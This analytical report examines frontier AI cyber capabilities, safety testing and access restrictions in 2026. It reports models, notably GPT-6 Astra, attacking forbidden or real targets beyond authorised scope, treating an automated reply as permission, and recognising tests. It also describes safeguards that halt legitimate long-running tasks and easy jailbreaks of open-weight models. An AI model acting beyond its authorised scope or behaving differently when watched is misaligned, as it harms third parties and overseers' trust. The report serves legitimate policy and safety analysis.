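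| 17 actions by Claude Mythos 5, 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts to compromise real people and organisations during AISI's tests in July |

The July count comes from Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It isn't comparable with the other figures because it is a number of actions, not a rate, and Astra wasn't among the models tested. The tests also ran on the live internet with some safety filters disabled, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

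The 29.2% and 12% figures are harder to reconcile because both describe Astra in AISI's simulations. No whole number of runs out of 499 rounds to 29.2%, so that later figure must come from different runs or a different way of averaging. Counting only completed attacks should lower the figure, so a stricter definition can't explain the increase. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the first count, and may have changed the scenarios.

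OpenAI also had evidence for its claim. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In simulations of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI employees, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.

Both sets of results can be true. Completing a supply-chain attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model may try and fail. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often overall. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of shortcut that led to the Hugging Face attack without learning to avoid every other way of breaking out of an exercise. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to imitate that incident, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

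Astra's rate fell from 12% to 0.4% when AISI's instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. Astra's greater respect for stated limits might therefore do little to protect a customer who forgets to set one.

Astra often suspected that AISI's network was simulated, and it might behave better if it believed the targets were real. The same uncertainty about how Astra would behave outside a test applies to OpenAI's favourable results. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The essay *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that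 some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

OpenAI's claim is therefore too broad. Astra follows explicit restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's test suggests that it can be more dangerous than Sol when nobody has stated the limits.

### Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule

OpenAI must halt a Critical model's development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection, but it does not appear to have published a separate document that sets one. In its September announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking hardened systems and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model.

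These are goals, and OpenAI gave no test results or error rates that would show whether a safeguard had met them. Its private safeguards report may be more precise. If so, OpenAI may have complied without letting outsiders check.

Whether the pauses satisfied the rule depends on when the rule took effect. If it took effect with the finding of 1 September, OpenAI had little reason left to halt, because it had already put new requirements in place and restarted its largest training run four days earlier. OpenAI doesn't say when its reviewers actually reached the finding, so the restart may have come before or after it.

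If the rule took effect on 7 August, OpenAI's position is weaker. The company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security controls, but the rule calls for a halt to development, with no exception for compliant work. OpenAI was also still putting the new controls in place, though it could reply that it announced them the same day, and it spent the following weeks strengthening its protections against misuse.

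The earlier date seems more consistent with OpenAI's practice. In February it applied the High safeguards as soon as it couldn't rule out that rating, and there is more reason for caution at a more dangerous level. If the earlier date is right, the pauses served the rule's purpose, because OpenAI gave up valuable training time to make its systems safer, but they were not the halt that the framework describes. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the date of its finding, the requirements it set before restarting and a list of the work that continued in between.

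### Staged access and friction for ordinary users

A limited group of organisations in Daybreak received Astra first, on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. OpenAI opened access to advanced cyber work more slowly, first to a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue.

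In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its normal safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind a hired tester carries out, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Blue, Astra also completed every request to find, analyse or patch vulnerabilities, but only 3.5% of the most sensitive requests.

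These figures suggest that Blue covers most of what a software company needs to secure its own products. They also show how little proof unverified users, including students and volunteers who maintain small programs, can get from Astra.

OpenAI warned that its safeguards could also slow or stop work that doesn't appear to be about cybersecurity, especially long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue. A task that stops in the API can't resume, so a company might find in the morning that its overnight job ended after an hour. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with work more at launch than it ultimately wanted, but didn't estimate how many legitimate tasks they would interrupt.

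On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High. They had the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models, so customers could move to a newer model without accepting all of Astra's restrictions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to the behaviour AISI had seen in Astra, on the grounds that today's protections may not be enough for later models.

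The decision suggests OpenAI was willing to hold back a finished model over its behaviour, even after releasing one it had rated Critical. It also shows that the improvement OpenAI reported between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra did not carry over reliably to the next version. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in a median of 15.4 hours, down from 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. That test measured ability, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem that stopped GPT-6.1.

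In November, OpenAI gave its second Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley (2026) describes as an Astra model in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes within the scope researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI first offered it to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, with stricter identity checks and additional monitoring.

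OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. The company reported at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. Accounts of the model's work on Linux differ. CyberScoop reported that the model had developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch described a $1.2 million search that prepared patches for 948 potential issues. TechCrunch's description is a much weaker claim about the model's skill, because a potential issue may turn out to be harmless.

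Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue still put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

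## Open-weight models, rivals and how long a restriction holds

Security researchers who object to OpenAI's limits have a good case if attackers can download a model nearly as capable as the restricted ones. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best restricted models on cyber tasks. Restricting a frontier model therefore gives defenders time, and the restriction's value depends on what they do before open models catch up.

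### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

When an intruder asks GPT-6 Astra for an exploit, the request goes to OpenAI's servers, where a classifier can scan it and staff can ban the account. An intruder can instead download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, where nobody else sees the request and there is no account to ban. Identity checks don't help, because anyone with a copy of the file can use it. The developer can't recall downloaded copies or repair their safeguards later.

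Open-weight models are released with their trained refusals, but these don't last, because the model keeps the underlying skill. Anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing, using far less computing power than it took to build. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

Many attackers wouldn't need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, only occasionally refused tasks set by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the institute's American counterpart, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attempted exploits and simulated attacks without its safeguards preventing it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano,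 Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models. Anthropic, which published that comparison, competes with Zhipu, but the government tests of other open models also suggest weak safeguards.

The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could monitor its customers. But any company can host an open model, and a customer banned by one host can look for a less careful one.

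### What the developers publish about cyber testing

Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data and exercises of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. In results published with the announcement, the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified the results.

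Anthropic had not described any attempt to remove the hacking skill from Mythos Preview, but Moonshot's comparison comes close to showing what such an attempt would do. Filtering doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, though the filtered model still beat its predecessor. This fits Anthropic's view that a good programming model picks up much of the hacking skill anyway. Filtering should at least last longer than refusal training, because an attacker would have to teach the model what it never learned.

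Moonshot also said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Other companies in effect set that limit. Once OpenAI has a stronger model, Moonshot can publish an equally strong one without extending the frontier. But if OpenAI had restricted access to its model, attackers would gain a great deal from Moonshot's release.

Public evidence about the cyber capabilities of Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models comes mostly from outside testers. In October, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. If publishing weights counts as an export, those rules could slow open-weight releases more than any developer's own policy.

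### How AISI measured the lag

AISI gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. AISI also ran the models on the 32-step simulated company network it had used for Mythos Preview, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. It then looked for the older closed model with the most similar results.

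| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside AISI's headline range, but attackers can choose the better open model. Four months after OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, GLM-5.2 matched that model on the short tasks. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's tests of models from early and mid-2025. Open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

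AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few network ranges. A bigger limitation is that the measurement can't show how long open models would take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had caught up only with models that came before those two.

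Kimi K3, released in July, averaged 17 steps on the network. Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, had averaged 16, so this result fits AISI's range. Kimi K3 also finished the network once in ten attempts. But on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's code engine, it did not run its own code in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 on average, as UK AISI and CAISI reported.

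By mid-September, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had followed. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Anthropic presented it as the arrival of Mythos-like capabilities after only five months. But six to seven months before mid-September is February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI also found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill. So although GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, it was probably still some way behind Mythos Preview.

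### What a lag of that size is worth

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security professionals for comparison and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

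If task length doubles every D months and open models trail by L months, frontier models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long.

| Doubling time | Frontier advantage with a 4-month lag | Frontier advantage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |

These figures are rough because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and has timed human experts on only about a third of its tasks. They also understate what models can do, because AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens.

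Faster progress gives verified defenders a bigger advantage over people with open models, but not more time. A skill that appears in a restricted model today reaches everyone after the lag, however quickly the frontier moves in the meantime. Organisations that wait for access get less than the full lag. A water company that joined Project Glasswing in early June had just over three months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

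If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. This date range is a guess, because Astra may be harder to match than the models AISI compared. But AISI said in December that it had no evidence the acceleration since April would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

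### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's framework covers the case where a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

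The rationale for the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve less once attackers can get the same help from another. If GPT refuses to write an exploit that GLM will write, the refusal deprives the library developer of a useful proof but delays an intruder by perhaps an hour. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it showed that weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

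An obvious objection is that the clause rewards carelessness. A company that publishes a dangerous model makes it easier for its competitors to relax their safeguards, and their customers may press them to do so. OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than the rival to avoid a "race to the bottom". That requirement is weak when the rival's model has no effective safeguards, since almost any filter would satisfy it.

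The real constraint is therefore the ban on meaningfully increasing overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as meaningful. Small increases can add up across an industry. If five developers in turn each accepted a 5% rise as too small to matter, total risk would rise by about 28%.

OpenAI's clause is also loosely worded. It refers only to safeguards "in that capability area", which could mean all of cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 might justify easier access to the kinds of help it already provides, but not weaker protections around Astra's ability to break hardened systems. The clause would be much easier to defend if it limited any adjustment to the specific help that the rival's model gives.

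### Attacks with ARTEX

Attackers' use of the tool ARTEX offers some evidence of which models they choose. A developer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised penetration tests. It directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion but has no model of its own, so each user connects it to one. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August.

Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' copies that investigators analysed. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the FBI's explanation that the models were capable enough and relatively cheap, and had no visible guardrails when users described the work as penetration testing. Some attackers probably used these models through an online service, so weak safeguards may have mattered more to them than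 being able to download the weights.

Attackers have also misused restricted models. One used ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code to attack South Korean banks and exposed the data of about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon found another group stealing the keys that customers use to access AI models and using them to search for more.

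In one of the largest cases, South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. In another, in October, attackers tried to reach more than 2,250 customers of the software company ConnectWise, and the security firm Huntress found that they had compromised at least 162. No one has established how many of these attacks would have succeeded without AI.

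International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* reports that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours, though the FBI described this as the fastest case, not an average. The South Korean institutions also lacked basic protections such as a second login check. These attacks are therefore good evidence that cheap models help criminals against poorly defended targets, but weak evidence about hardened ones.

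The developer took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that Check Point Research still found 1,608 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in November. If a developer published a model's weights and later withdrew them, copies would likewise keep circulating.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of the programming language PHP fixed a serious flaw known as PHP2Shell. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit it four days earlier. Five days after the fix, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed the flaw as exploited. In one campaign, intruders took over 24 firewalls, and researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

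Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains that an exploit for this flaw has to be adapted to each target. In the security company's tests, frontier models adapted it within hours, while the open models it tried never succeeded. But open models can do comparable work on other software. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

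IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites after the PHP fix. On networks where the hosting company installs updates, 95.6% of sites showed a fixed version within two days. On cloud servers, where each owner has to install updates, the figure was 12.5% within two days and 22.7% after two weeks. Some owners may have installed a fix that doesn't change the version number, so the true cloud figure could be higher.

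The share of cloud sites that were patched rose by about ten percentage points between the second day and the end of the second week. At that pace, patching the rest would take another three months. It will probably take longer, because two-thirds of the unpatched cloud sites were already at least four versions behind on 22 October, and few of those updated.

### The "vulnpocalypse" warning

Between 12 and 17 November, four important US systems failed. Microsoft's email and office services went down, a network fault grounded flights across the country, bank customers couldn't withdraw money, and the National Security Agency's classified internal network stopped working. According to the Chinese-language World Journal's *4大重要系統6天接連出錯只是「漏洞浩劫」的第一章*, Fortune reported on 18 November that the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth had called the past week the "opening chapter" of a "vulnpocalypse".

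No public evidence shows that AI, or any attacker, caused the four failures. Perlroth herself accepted that faulty updates explained most of them, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*. Microsoft blamed a software defect, a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity. The Transportation Department blamed a router that a contractor's work had introduced. The bank trouble apparently began with a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, according to Business Standard's *Global tech outages expose need for stronger digital risk safeguards* (2026).

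AI may have contributed indirectly, by finding so many flaws that companies have to install fixes in a hurry. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities in November, up from 63 a year earlier. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA failure to a software patch, so that failure is the best candidate for an indirect link, but he didn't say that AI had found the flaw. The fault in the flight network came from replacing old cables and had no obvious connection to patching.

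Perlroth also said the mean time to exploit a vulnerability had fallen to "NEGATIVE SEVEN DAYS", meaning that exploitation starts on average a week before the fix. One very early exploit can make such a mean misleading. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after their fixes and a tenth 97 days before its fix, the mean would be minus seven days, but patching within two days would have protected defenders against nine of the ten flaws.

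### Whether the gates help more than they hurt

People who think restrictions mainly hinder defenders can point to ARTEX, whose users mostly relied on models without effective gates, and to Hugging Face, whose responders had to use open models when frontier models refused to help. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital can also run an open model privately, without sending details of its unpatched flaws to another company.

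The case for delay depends on open models still lacking some capabilities. They failed to adapt the PHP exploit in Hacktron's tests, and none is known to match GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network. With its safeguards off, Astra took over that network at a median cost of $168, according to Help Net Security. ARTEX's users would be a far greater threat with a model like that. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. The PHP figures suggest that most organisations that run their own servers can't act that fast.

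It therefore makes sense to keep strict limits on exploit skills that only frontier models have, and to lift those limits as open models catch up. Once a free model can give the same help, refusing it to a student does little to stop an attacker. The delay that restrictions create is most useful when one company can fix software for all its users, as the managed hosts did with PHP in two days, and does very little for a library that runs its own server and hasn't installed an update in months.
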